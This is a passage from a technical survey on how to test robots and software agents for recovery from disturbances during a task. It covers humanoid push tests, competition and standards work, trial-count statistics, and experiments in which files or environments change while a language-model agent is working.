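The velocity changes for the G1 are calculated from its mass and the impulse. The humanoid in *iGPC* seems to withstand much harder pushes than the one in *RecoverFormer*, but the two tests define failure differently. *iGPC* counts a fall only when the knees, pelvis, torso or head press on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row. A robot that leaned 50° and caught itself would pass this test but fail the one in *RecoverFormer*.

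*RecoverFormer* also reports that the robot's tilt peaked at 7° after a 100 N push and 20° after a 250 N push. The tilt grew faster than the force, since proportional growth would have given 17.5° at 250 N. These figures don't support the paper's claim that tilt grows more slowly than force, which it takes as a sign of learned damping.

*ADP* (2026) summarizes its simulated results with J₈₀, the largest impulse at which the robot's success rate, averaged over four push directions, is still above 80%. J₈₀ makes controllers easy to compare, but the average can hide frequent failures in one direction. A robot that always survives pushes from three directions and survives only 25% from the fourth still averages 81%. The test raises the velocity change in steps of 0.5 m/s, so for a 50 kg robot it can't distinguish limits less than 25 N·s apart.

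*LocoWM* (2026) avoids the first problem by mapping success against both force and direction. Its robot carries a load, and a trial succeeds only if the load stays on.

*Booster Lab* (2026) hit a real Booster T1 humanoid with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. The paper estimates an impulse of up to about 50 N·s and shows the robot recovering without a fall. A ball that drops 1.3 m reaches about 5 m/s, so 50 N·s is all of this ball's momentum. The robot would receive less if the ball kept moving forward after the impact, or if 1.3 m was the ball's height above the floor rather than the distance it fell.

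Other hardware results are demonstrations. *ADP* shows a real robot recovering from repeated pushes. In *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025), testers pushed a real G1 in random directions while it walked. When it fell, it could get up and continue walking.

### Delivering the same push twice

People can't easily repeat a shove by hand. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* that testers had rarely been able to standardise hand pushes, kicks or swung balls. They tried a machine that uses compressed air to drive a rod into the robot, testing it on the two-legged robot Digit as it walked in place with each of three controllers.

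RoboCup, an international robot football competition, uses a cheaper method. Its *RC HL 2024 Rules* (2024) describe the push test for adult-size humanoids as follows.

1. The organisers hang a padded plastic bottle, partly filled with sand, on a rope 1.5 to 2 m long. It weighs 3 kg at first, and a team that succeeds can move on to 5 or 10 kg.
2. The team chooses how far to pull the bottle back, up to three-quarters of the rope's length.
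3. The bottle hits the robot from the front, from the back, and then once more from either side, in any order, while the robot walks in place. It should strike at the height of the robot's centre of mass if possible.
4. The referee judges whether the robot has returned to a stable walk. Three recoveries are a full success, and two are a partial success.

With a 2 m rope and the maximum pull, the bottle drops 0.68 m and arrives at 3.6 m/s. A 3 kg bottle then carries 11 N·s and a 10 kg bottle 36 N·s. To compare robots of different sizes, the rules use the score

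M = √(H/h_c) × (m_B/m_R) × (h_i/h_c)

Here H is the distance the bottle drops, m_B and m_R are the masses of the bottle and the robot, h_c is the height of the robot's centre of mass, and h_i is the height of the bottle's centre of mass at impact. If the bottle stops completely when it hits the robot, the first two factors of the score multiplied by √2 equal the distance to the capture point as a fraction of h_c. Two robots with the same score therefore need equally long steps relative to h_c when they are hit at the centre of mass.

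Teams can try repeatedly within their 25 minutes, so the score doesn't measure reliability. A robot that recovers from each push half the time has a 12.5% chance of recovering from all three in a single attempt, but a 49% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

*RoboCup 2022 AdultSize Winner NimbRo*, by Pavlichenko, Ficht and colleagues, describes a gait based on capture steps that their team used when it won the adult-size technical challenges in 2022. Those challenges cover several skills, so the win doesn't directly measure push recovery. The humanoid league has since merged with another league to form RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League*, which held its first competition in 2026.

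### The EUROBENCH test beds

The European project EUROBENCH aimed to make such measurements comparable between laboratories. Tecnalia's *By standardizing the robot benchmarking process* describes plans for two test facilities, one for humanoids and one for wearable robots such as exoskeletons. In *COMTEST Project*, Lippi, Mergner and colleagues (2021) developed a test stand that disturbs a robot's posture in ways based on studies of human balance. *Benchmarking Dynamic Balancing Controllers for Humanoid Robots* used a EUROBENCH facility to compare balancing methods on the humanoid REEM-C. The measures included how far the robot's centre of mass moved and how long it took to settle.

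*A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots* (2023) describes a related test bed with a motorised pendulum. *Dysturbance* (2020) first outlined the design, which borrows from the Charpy test, where a pendulum strikes a sample of material to measure its toughness. The test bed has five procedures: single impacts, repeated pushes with a set movement or a set force, and slow pushes with gradually increasing movement or force.

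For single impacts, the operators specify both the impulse and the energy, because blows with the same impulse can have different energies. A 10 kg weight moving at 2.5 m/s and a 5 kg weight moving at 5 m/s both carry 25 N·s of momentum, but the lighter one has twice the energy. The developers first tried peak force in place of impulse, but this didn't work because the length of the contact changed with the energy.

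Calculating the impulse from the pendulum's starting position was not accurate enough either. In trials on a dummy, the calculated and measured values differed by an average factor of 0.59 because the calculation assumed a rigid impact that stopped the pendulum completely. The same error could affect the estimates for RoboCup's bottle and the ball that hit the Booster T1. The developers got more reliable values by measuring the pendulum's speed before and after contact.

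They then ran 1,120 trials over about four days on Alter-Ego, a humanoid upper body on two wheels, with ten trials for each condition. The impulse of repeated impacts typically varied by only about 0.37 N·s. Ten trials are enough to find roughly where the robot starts to fall, but not to show that a given push is safe. Even if the robot survives all ten, its true chance of falling could be as high as about 26%.

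The results, scaled to a medium-sized person, go into a standard datasheet. The scaling adjusts for weight and width, because a heavy robot with a wide base is harder to tip over than a light, narrow one of the same height.

### Formal standards

Formal standards are less advanced than the test equipment. The standards organisation ASTM opened a proposal for a push test in June 2023, with Weng as the technical contact. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives the lack of an existing standard in the area as the reason for the proposal. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed this proposal and no active standards.

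The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing safety requirements for industrial robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. The standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. Its public summary covers hazards in workplaces closed to the public and doesn't mention a push test. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be finished before mid-2028.

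*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by the Humanoid Study Group of the engineering association IEEE, devotes a chapter to stability. Prather explains in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the study is a roadmap, not a standard, and that the group calls for new ways to test stability and falls.

### Which of these advantages do robot arms lack?

Push tests have the advantages of physical units, a clear failure and a theory of what the robot can survive. Robot-arm tests already use physical units to some extent. Morrison and colleagues, for example, set a minimum distance and rotation for each moved object. But distance alone is a poor measure of difficulty, which also depends on how late in the reach the object moves. Pushes can be scaled to a different robot using its mass and height, but there is no accepted way to scale an object's shift to a different arm or gripper.

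Failure is fairly clear in both walking and manipulation, where a tester can check, for example, whether a cup reached the shelf. But a fall is easier to detect automatically, and the same definition works for almost any walking task, while each manipulation task needs its own test of success.

Tests of legged robots and robot arms differ most in the theory available for predicting recovery. Testers can use the capture point to estimate, before pushing a legged robot, roughly how far it must step to regain its balance. No comparable formula shows whether a robot arm can recover when a cup is lying on its side, so *RoboRecover* ran four reference policies from every candidate state to find out.

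Under GG-CNN's velocity law, the robot closes the gap to a moved object at a known rate, so for a single grasp, a tester could calculate the latest moment at which the robot could still follow the object. No similar calculation exists for a learned policy that has to pick up a dropped cup, reopen a closed drawer and then finish the original task.

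## Can another laboratory repeat a mid-task perturbation test?

Another laboratory can repeat a simulated disturbance almost exactly, and it can come close on a real robot if a machine applies the disturbance. It usually can't repeat a move made by hand, because published descriptions often leave out how far, in which direction or when the object moved. Many tests also include so few trials that two laboratories couldn't tell whether their results agreed.

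### What varies when a person moves the object

Small differences in how far an object is moved can change what a trial tests. In Grant and colleagues' simulation, lucky successes were common when the target moved 2 cm but rare when it moved 5 cm. A person who slides a cup 5 cm instead of the intended 2 cm has made the test much harder to pass by luck.

The direction in which the object moves can also affect how the robot recovers. *ARSTAG*, which describes a system that generates robot training data from a single photograph, shows an operator moving a cone while one arm of a two-armed robot reaches for it. The robot withdraws that arm and picks up the cone with the other. If the operator had moved the cone the same distance the other way, the first arm might have reached it without a switch. The pictures show the direction of the move, but the paper doesn't give the distance, and it gives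 the timing only as during the approach, before the gripper touched the cone.

People also can't time their moves precisely. If a gripper approaches an object at 20 cm per second and the tester acts a quarter of a second late, the gripper is 5 cm closer than planned.

*Imagining Recovery* reports simulated trials in which the instruction changed from picking up one object to picking up another. π0.5 succeeded in 87% of trials when the change came early and in none when it came midway or late. Two laboratories could therefore report 87% and 0% for the same policy and the same change if they timed it differently. Timing mattered less for physical disturbances in that paper.

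Testers also choose moments from which recovery looks possible, and that choice affects the score. Suppose a policy recovers from 90% of early perturbations and 10% of late ones. A tester who makes half of the perturbations early will measure a 50% recovery rate, while one who makes 80% of them early will measure 74%.

A program can introduce the same kind of selection. The software in *Imagining Recovery* knocks the real arm by turning every joint a random amount. It rejects any knock that would leave the gripper less than 10 cm above the table and draws a new one. This protects the robot, but it also excludes positions as low as the gripper would be while grasping a small object.

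A tester who knows which policy is running may move the object a little less, or a little earlier, for the policy they expect to do well. Choosing the distance, direction and timing at random before each trial would remove most of the tester's freedom to do this.

### How many trials are enough?

*ARSTAG* labels its real-robot recoveries as selected examples and doesn't say how many attempts the recordings came from. Its success rates come from separate sets of 40 trials in which nobody moved the target, so they don't measure recovery. In one set, the robot picked up the cone in 31 of 40 trials, a success rate of 78% with a 95% interval of about 62% to 88%.

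The paper does count recoveries in simulation. After a forced missed grasp that also displaced the object, a policy trained with disturbances succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 16 of 40 for a policy trained without them. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second policy was also trained without random control delays, so practice at recovering may not explain the whole difference.

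Even a perfect score says little if the number of trials is small. If the true recovery rate is p, a policy recovers in all n trials with probability pⁿ. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Result | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% |

A policy that recovers from five disturbances in five trials could therefore fail about half the time in longer use. Other methods give somewhat different lower limits on the recovery rate. A one-sided calculation, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the low end, gives 55%, and the Wilson interval gives 57%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends the exact or Wilson method for rates near 0 or 100%, where the usual approximation is unreliable.

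Comparing two policies takes many more trials. A common formula for the number needed per policy is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and p̄ is their average. The constants set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Testers need 82 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from 80%, and 356 to tell 60% from 70%. *Physical AI* also gives the figure of 356.

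A policy with a true rate of 60% would match or beat one with a true rate of 80% in about 36% of comparisons with five trials each, and in about 11% with 20 trials each.

Most real-robot tests are in this range. *PhAIL* (2026), which introduces a shared real-robot benchmark, surveyed 13 papers on VLAs and related policies. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, calculates that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about ±10 points.

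### Trials that are not independent

These calculations assume that each trial is independent of the others. Trials in one session share the same lighting, camera position and operator, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester runs m trials per session and the correlation between trials in a session is ρ, then n trials carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten trials per session and a correlation of 0.2, 100 trials are worth about 36, and the 82 trials needed to tell 60% from 80% become about 230.

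*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial work, has a stronger version of this problem because the robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper recommends treating whole runs as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs. A perturbation test needs the same treatment if the tester disturbs the robot several times in one run.

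The variety of disturbances also matters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects are tested, and that repeating trials with the same few objects doesn't strengthen it. Similarly, 100 repetitions of one 10 cm shift to the left measure recovery from that shift precisely but give little information about other shifts.

Retraining adds another source of variation. Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, tested 20 saved networks for each method, five from each of four training runs, with 100 simulated trials per network. In a task where the object moved as the gripper approached, one method's success rate averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between networks. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points with 100 trials per network. A laboratory that retrains the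 policy could therefore get a noticeably different result even with an identical disturbance.

Testers can save trials by giving both policies the same layouts and disturbances. At best, when the better policy succeeds everywhere the weaker one does, about 40 pairs are enough to tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one. Pairing saves nothing if it has no effect on the outcomes. Sequential tests, which let testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can also reduce the number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends efficient comparison to measures other than success or failure. In a recovery test, these could include the time the robot takes to recover.

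### Four ways to standardise the disturbance

| Method | What it fixes | What it loses in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Measured displacement | Distance, direction and rotation | The irregular moves people make when they aren't following marks |
| Trigger tied to task progress | The stage at which the change arrives | Interruptions at arbitrary moments |
| Machine that applies the change | Path, speed and force | Human hands in the camera's view and movements the machine can't make |
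| Replay in simulation | The exact state of the robot and objects | Real cameras, friction and contact |

**Measured displacement** is the cheapest option. The GG-CNN trials set a minimum distance and rotation, but a minimum alone lets one tester move objects much further than another. Testers could mark the starting and final positions on the table, or match them to a transparent image laid over the live camera view. The speed and timing of the move would still depend on the tester.

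**Triggering a disturbance by task progress** makes its timing more consistent. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines each simulated disturbance by the stage that triggers it and its duration. For example, the target object moves during the approach, and its destination moves after the grasp.

*GAINS* (2026), a paper on learning from human interventions, starts the perturbation on contact in two of its tasks. When the robot touches a cabinet, the software either adds noise to the robot's commands or forces its hand away from the handle. When the robot touches a rope, the software doubles the commanded movement and, in half the episodes, also reverses its vertical direction.

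When contact triggers the disturbance, a policy that never reaches the cabinet is never disturbed. Leaving those trials out would make a weak policy look better at recovery, while counting them as failed recoveries would confuse failing to reach the cabinet with failing to recover. Testers therefore have to report how many trials reached the trigger.

Time-based triggers avoid this but can fire at the wrong stage of the task. *Imagining Recovery* calculates its trigger times from the fastest undisturbed run, so a slower run will be at an earlier stage when the change occurs.

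**A machine**, such as the pendulums and compressed-air rods used on legged robots, can repeat the same movement many times. Park and colleagues put a cube on a motorised camera slider that moved at constant speed, and tested a diffusion policy ten times in each of five directions. The policy picked up the cube in 21 of 50 runs when it always carried out eight actions per prediction, and in 46 of 50 when it carried out fewer per prediction near the cube and more elsewhere, with an average close to eight.

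The difference is far too large to be chance, but another laboratory couldn't set up the same test because the paper doesn't give the slider's speed. Steady movement in a straight line is also easier to anticipate than a shove, and it mainly tests tracking. A second robot arm could make more varied moves, such as taking an object out of the gripper, but the arm would appear in the camera images and probably look unlike anything in the demonstrations.

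The robot can also disturb itself, as in *Imagining Recovery*, where the arm's motors produce repeatable knocks. A real collision would also apply an outside force to the arm, which the robot might sense.

The same paper shows how much harder objects are to control. When the operator moved them, only their identities and rough layout stayed the same within a pair. Freezing the arm during the move removed the timing problem, but then the robot never had to react during a motion.

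**Replay in simulation**, as in RoboRecover, gives every policy almost exactly the same starting state. But it can leave out the disturbance itself, because the policy takes over only after things have gone wrong. Simulators that do apply a disturbance during the run often simplify it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for example, represents a knock on the arm as a single jump in joint position, without simulating the force.

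### Scripted faults in the ARIAC competition

The most complete published scripts for mid-task faults come from the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 2017. Teams write control software for simulated factory robots, and the organisers introduce faults during the run.

ARIAC's 2023 *Agility Challenges* lists eight kinds of problem, including dropped parts, disabled robots, sensor blackouts and urgent new orders. A simulated person may also walk toward a robot to get in its way. The organisers write the faults into a configuration file, so every team can face the same ones. One example makes the gripper drop the second red pump five seconds after picking it up. Others disable a robot after 10 seconds, when it places a particular part, or when the team submits a particular order.

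These triggers are not equally fair to fast and slow teams. At 10 seconds, one robot may be carrying a part while another is still reaching for it. Placing a green sensor is the same event for every team, whenever it happens. The dropped-pump trigger combines elapsed time with an event, and a fast robot may have put the pump down before the five seconds are over.

The rules also determine whether recovery is possible. Only the first parts placed in a tray can be faulty, so a replacement always works. In another challenge, the factory doesn't contain enough parts to complete an order, and the correct response is to submit it incomplete. Robot-arm tests usually keep the goal attainable, so they don't check whether a robot can recognize an unattainable one.

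ARIAC tests how software plans after a fault more than whether it notices one. NIST's *Agility Challenges*, from the 2024 edition, explains that the software can read messages stating whether the gripper is holding a part and which robots and sensors are working. A policy that relies on camera images has to infer this from those images.

The competition's results don't include recovery rates either. According to NIST's *ARIAC Results*, the 2024 ranking combined performance, efficiency and cost with the scores of three judges, so a team could place well by recovering often or by working quickly when nothing went wrong.

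An early version of the rules came closer to measuring recovery. Its *competition specifications* called for five trials of an ordinary task, five of the same task with dropped products, and five with an urgent order added partway through. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the drops lowered a team's score, though five trials per group are enough to detect only a very large effect.

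The 2025 ARIAC contest moved to a simulated factory for electric-vehicle batteries but kept the equipment faults and changing priorities, according to *ARIAC 2025 Registration Open*. NIST says it uses lessons from the contest to shape standard metrics and test methods for robot agility.

### Guidance for tests on real robots

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives the most directly useful advice for real-robot tests, although it doesn't discuss mid-task perturbations. It recommends writing detailed success criteria in advance, matching the starting layouts, and alternating between policies within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. It also recommends an evaluator who didn't give the demonstrations, because demonstrators know how to set up a scene so that the robot succeeds.

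Their experience shows why these precautions matter. Three of the authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the attempt a failure and one a success. A recovery test creates more ambiguous cases like this, since a robot may pick up a dropped cup but leave it lying on its side.

In another experiment, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight trials from the same starting layouts. A drop that large would happen by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. If the testers had also started moving the shirt after the reorganisation, they could easily have blamed that disturbance for a failure that the room had caused. A recovery test therefore needs undisturbed trials from the same session.

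In a recovery test, it is harder to keep the evaluator from knowing which policy is running. CoRe, for example, is easy to recognise because it pauses to plan. One person could move the object according to a schedule drawn in advance, while another judges only the final state from a photograph.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend describing failures, since policies with similar success rates can have different weaknesses. One policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 trials, and another did so in 14. When the first policy failed, it had usually missed the grasp or dropped the bar. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes failed to put it on the tray. A tester would probably learn more about the first policy's weakness by knocking the bar out of the gripper, and more about the second's by moving the tray.

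### Can laboratories share the work?

A single laboratory may struggle to run hundreds of trials. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread the work across seven academic institutions that use the same type of robot. Evaluators can choose their own tasks and scenes, and they compare two policies at a time. Together they ran more than 600 paired comparisons on seven policies. The paper reports that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at one location.

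The same design could work for disturbances made by hand. Each evaluator could move objects in their own way, as long as they kept the move as similar as possible for both policies in a pair. The results would cover a wide variety of moves and show which policy recovers more often, but they wouldn't give another laboratory a recovery rate to check for any particular disturbance.

Laboratories that share the work still need statistics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. It also notes that AutoEval, a system for automatic tests on real robots, treats differences of 10 percentage points either way as natural variation.

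A laboratory can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to do this while keeping the confidence intervals valid. Such methods use paired real and simulated trials to estimate and correct the simulator's error. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one of them saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the real and simulated results agree closely, and none when they are nearly unrelated.

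For mid-task perturbations, that agreement may be poor, as the gap between π0.5's simulated and real results in *Imagining Recovery* suggests.

### What testers need to publish

Besides the robot's chunk and timing settings, another laboratory needs the following facts to repeat a test and interpret the result.

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Distance, direction, rotation and speed of the change | Nobody else can reproduce the moving cube, even though a machine moved it |
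| The trigger, how long the change lasts, and how many trials reached the trigger | The same policy can score 87% or 0%, and policies that fail early may escape the test |
| Rules for rejecting a disturbance or a moment | Favouring early moves can raise a recovery rate from 50% to 74% |
| Any signal that tells the robot about the fault | Software that receives a message about a dropped part looks as capable as a policy that notices the drop |
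| Success criteria, written in advance | Observers disagree about the same trial, as they did about the ice |
| Undisturbed trials from the same session and layouts | A change in the laboratory looks like an effect of the disturbance |
| Who made the change, and whether they knew which policy was running | A tester can make the test easier for one policy without meaning to |
| Successes and trials for each condition, grouped by session | Five successes in five trials look like reliable recovery, and 100 related trials look like 100 independent ones |
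| Number of separately trained networks | One unusually good network stands in for the whole method |
| How the testers selected any recordings | Viewers can't tell whether a recovery is typical |

Video of every disturbed trial would supply several of these facts, including distances and times that nobody measured during the test. *ARSTAG* comes close for its undisturbed cone trials, showing the first frame and outcome of all 40, including the failures.

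## What do the robot results suggest for testing software agents?

Software agents also fail when something changes partway through a task. In one experiment, three language models answered all 40 questions correctly when their files stayed the same, but only 15 to 24 when a file changed just after they had read it. Testers can borrow much of the design of such experiments from robotics. The main differences are that a software agent usually has to check for a change to notice it, and that some of its actions can't be undone.

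A *software agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a terminal. The model writes a command, and a program called a *harness* runs it. The harness then adds the result to the model's *context*, the text the model receives before choosing its next action.

Most of the perturbations used on robots have a software counterpart.

| Robot test | Software version | What the agent has to do |
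|---|---|---|
| Move the cup during the reach | Change a web page between two clicks | Read the page again and find the right button |
| Take the cup out of the gripper | Revert a file just after the agent has edited it | Discover that the edit is gone and redo it |
| Undo a finished step | Cancel a completed hotel booking while the agent is booking the train | Check the hotel again and rebook it |
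| Cover the camera | Return an old or empty result from a tool | Ask again |
| Put an obstacle in the way | Open a pop-up window or make a folder read-only | Close it or find another way |
| Change the instruction | Change the destination city halfway through | Drop the old goal and keep whatever still applies |

These pairings are analogies, and researchers have tested only some of them. *D-GARA* (2025) injects pop-ups, system alerts and app crashes while an agent operates an Android phone, and *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) interferes at a chosen step. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the hidden rules of an environment without telling the agent. None of the studies covered here tests an agent by cancelling a booking after it is finished.

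### Language models that drive robots

The closest link between the two fields is a general-purpose language model that controls a robot. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) connected a vision-language model to a robot arm without training it on any robot data. The model plans subgoals and proposes short movements, such as 12 mm forward, which an ordinary control program carries out. While the arm moves, a second copy of the model processes new images and can cancel the remaining movements.

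In simulation, the target or its destination moved up to three times per task, each time when the robot reached a preset point. In other tasks, the instruction changed.

| System | Target or destination moves (10 tasks) | Instruction changes (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| MotorMind | 90% | 60% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 70% | 20% |
| MolmoAct2 (VLA) | 50% | 0% |
| CaP-X (writes robot programs) | 20% | 60% |
| GR00T N1.5 (VLA) | 10% | 0% |

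The paper doesn't state how many times each system tried each task. Scores are all multiples of 10% on the set of ten tasks and multiples of 20% on the set of five, which suggests one attempt per task. If so, MotorMind succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts (95% interval of about 55% to nearly 100%) and 3 of 5 attempts (about 15% to 95%). Its lead over π0.5 when objects moved could easily be due to chance. The paper describes these trials as stress tests, not precise measurements.

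The trials on a real arm are more informative. Six combinations of object and container were each tested ten times undisturbed and ten times with a person moving or replacing the object. MotorMind succeeded in 59 of the 60 undisturbed trials and 55 of the 60 disturbed ones, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how far or when the person moved the objects.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares VLAs with agents that write programs to control the robot. In the Recova system, a VLA attempts the task, and a program written by a coding agent takes over when the VLA stalls or runs out of time.

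| Method | LIBERO-PRO | MolmoSpaces |
|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 (writes programs) | 23.2% | 21.0% |
| RATs (writes programs) | 43.8% | 38.0% |
| ASPIRE (writes programs) | 71.7% | Not reported |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 12.8% | 29.5% |
| MolmoAct2 (VLA) | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| Recova (both) | 78.8% | 64.9% |

The best program-writing agent did far better than the best VLA on LIBERO-PRO, but only slightly better on MolmoSpaces, another simulated benchmark. LIBERO-PRO swaps the objects or changes the instruction before the robot starts, so it tests how well agents handle variation in the initial state. All the figures except Recova's come from earlier papers.

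An advantage in tests like LIBERO-PRO may not carry over to changes made mid-task. CaP-Agent0, from the CaP-X project, beat π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO by 23.2% to 12.8%, but in the MotorMind trials with moving objects, CaP-X scored 20% and π0.5 scored 70%. One possible reason is that CaP-X runs a whole program before getting visual feedback, much as a robot does with a long action chunk. This is only a hypothesis, because the tasks differed and the second comparison is very small. It would apply equally to a software agent that writes one long script instead of several short commands.

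### Does ordinary success predict recovery?

Robots with similar success rates on undisturbed tasks can differ widely in how often they recover from disturbances, so testers report the two rates separately. This lesson appears to apply to software agents too.

The experiment with the 40 questions comes from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026). Before each run, a program replaced a fact in one or more files with a false one, such as a wrong year. The program restored the original, usually as soon as the agent had read the false version. The agent could still search and read the files before answering, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the restored file.

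| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files throughout | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| File changes, no warning | 20/40 | 15/40 | 24/40 |
| Agent receives an alert naming the file | 26/40 | 23/40 | 31/40 |
| Agent has to view the changes before answering | 36/40 | 31/40 | 38/40 |
| Software corrects or removes the old text in the agent's context | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 |

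All three models had a perfect clean score of 40, so you couldn't predict from those scores how often they would fail after a change. The drop from 40 is too large to be chance, though the difference between 15 and 24 could be.

Some of the successes without a warning may be like a robot's lucky grasp. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset based on Wikipedia, so a model may have learned the true answer in training and rejected the false file. Testers could check this by starting with the true fact and changing it to a made-up one, which no model could have learned in training.

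*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the two abilities differ, although the researchers changed the environment before the run. For each successful attempt at a terminal task, their program identified something the attempt relied on, such as a writable folder, and removed it. On one set of 140 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments (94.5% versus 89.4%) but less often in the altered ones (61.9% versus 74.2%).

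The agents often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out the cause and revise their approach. This resembles Pakdamansavoji's finding that robot arms usually turned toward a moved block but failed later. When the instruction mentioned the change without explaining how to respond, the agents regained a substantial part of the lost performance.

A single score from a changing environment can't show this difference. In *Gaia2* (2026), events occur in a simulated phone environment whether or not the agent acts. The best model tested, GPT-5, succeeded in 42% of attempts, which reflects the difficulty of both the tasks and the changes. MotorMind's 90% has the same limitation, since the paper gives no undisturbed success rate for those ten tasks.

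### Can every agent start from the same disturbed state?

Identical test conditions are easier to set up in software than in robotics, at least for files. A tester can save a *snapshot*, an exact copy of a folder or a whole virtual computer, and give it to every agent, rather than having to put physical objects back in position for each test.

Rerunning the agent up to the same point is much less reliable. *Chronicle* (2026) gives several reasons: language models can produce different outputs from the same input even at their most predictable setting, tools read outside information that may have changed, and retries change how many times a step runs.

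*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. It replays recorded actions, much as RoboRecover does.

1. The agent completes a task, and the testers keep the run only if replaying its actions succeeds every time.
2. They replay the run up to a chosen point and let a model take the task off course.
3. The agent then acts from the resulting error state for up to 1, 3 or 10 steps.
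4. The testers replay the remaining actions of the original run. The recovery counts if the task now succeeds and the screen also matches the earlier state.

The replay in step 4 can expose hidden damage, such as an altered settings file that leaves the screen looking the same. A robot test could use the same idea to check whether a drawer still contains its pen.

The agents rarely restored the earlier state when left to continue. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, did so less than 1% of the time. Telling agents to return to a particular earlier state raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so some could do it but didn't try.

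However, these rates don't measure recovery as robot researchers usually define it. An agent that left the error in place and reached the original goal another way would fail this test, because the replayed actions would no longer fit. Each agent also started from its own runs, so the comparison between agents has the same weakness as Yu and Qiu's robot trials, where each policy faced different problems.

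Returning to an earlier state also helped less in practice than it might have. Under the main method for describing the target state, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on whole tasks rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and both changes are similar in size to the variation between runs, so both could be due to chance.

A fair starting state for a software agent must include its context as well as the files. If the agent receives a changed file without having read the old version, it has no false belief to correct. Testers can let each agent read the file itself and then change the file immediately, as Liu, Fang and Qian did. They can also give every agent the same recorded history, but a model might respond differently to actions it didn't choose. None of the studies covered here measures how much this matters.

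### What a snapshot can't restore

Software is easier to reset than the physical world, where a knocked-over cup stays down, but harder to reset than RoboRecover's simulator, where everything can return to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Some actions are *compensable*, meaning that they can't be exactly reversed but another action can leave things in an acceptable state. A payment is plausibly compensable because it can be refunded, but a message that someone has already read may have no remedy.

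Testers can avoid harming anyone by using simulated services. *ARE* (2025), the platform Gaia2 runs on, provides apps such as email and shopping inside a simulated world. Testers can then include the mailbox and the bank balance in the test's snapshot.

The robot trials in *Imagining Recovery* counted collisions and emergency stops separately from success, which suggests that tests of software agents should score side effects as well as task completion. Suppose a booking site shows an error after taking a payment, and the agent pays again. A test that checked only for a valid booking would pass the agent, even though the customer has paid twice.

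### What if someone undoes a finished step?

A robot's camera shows changes in its view automatically, but a software agent receives only the results of its own commands unless the harness sends alerts. If someone reverts a file, the agent may therefore miss the change until it checks the file again, just as a robot would miss someone removing a pen from a drawer while its camera faced away.

Software agents' completed steps already get undone in ordinary use. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes several agents working on the same coding task. One agent created a file to use in its tests, and another then replaced it. The first agent did not detect the change and continued with the wrong file.

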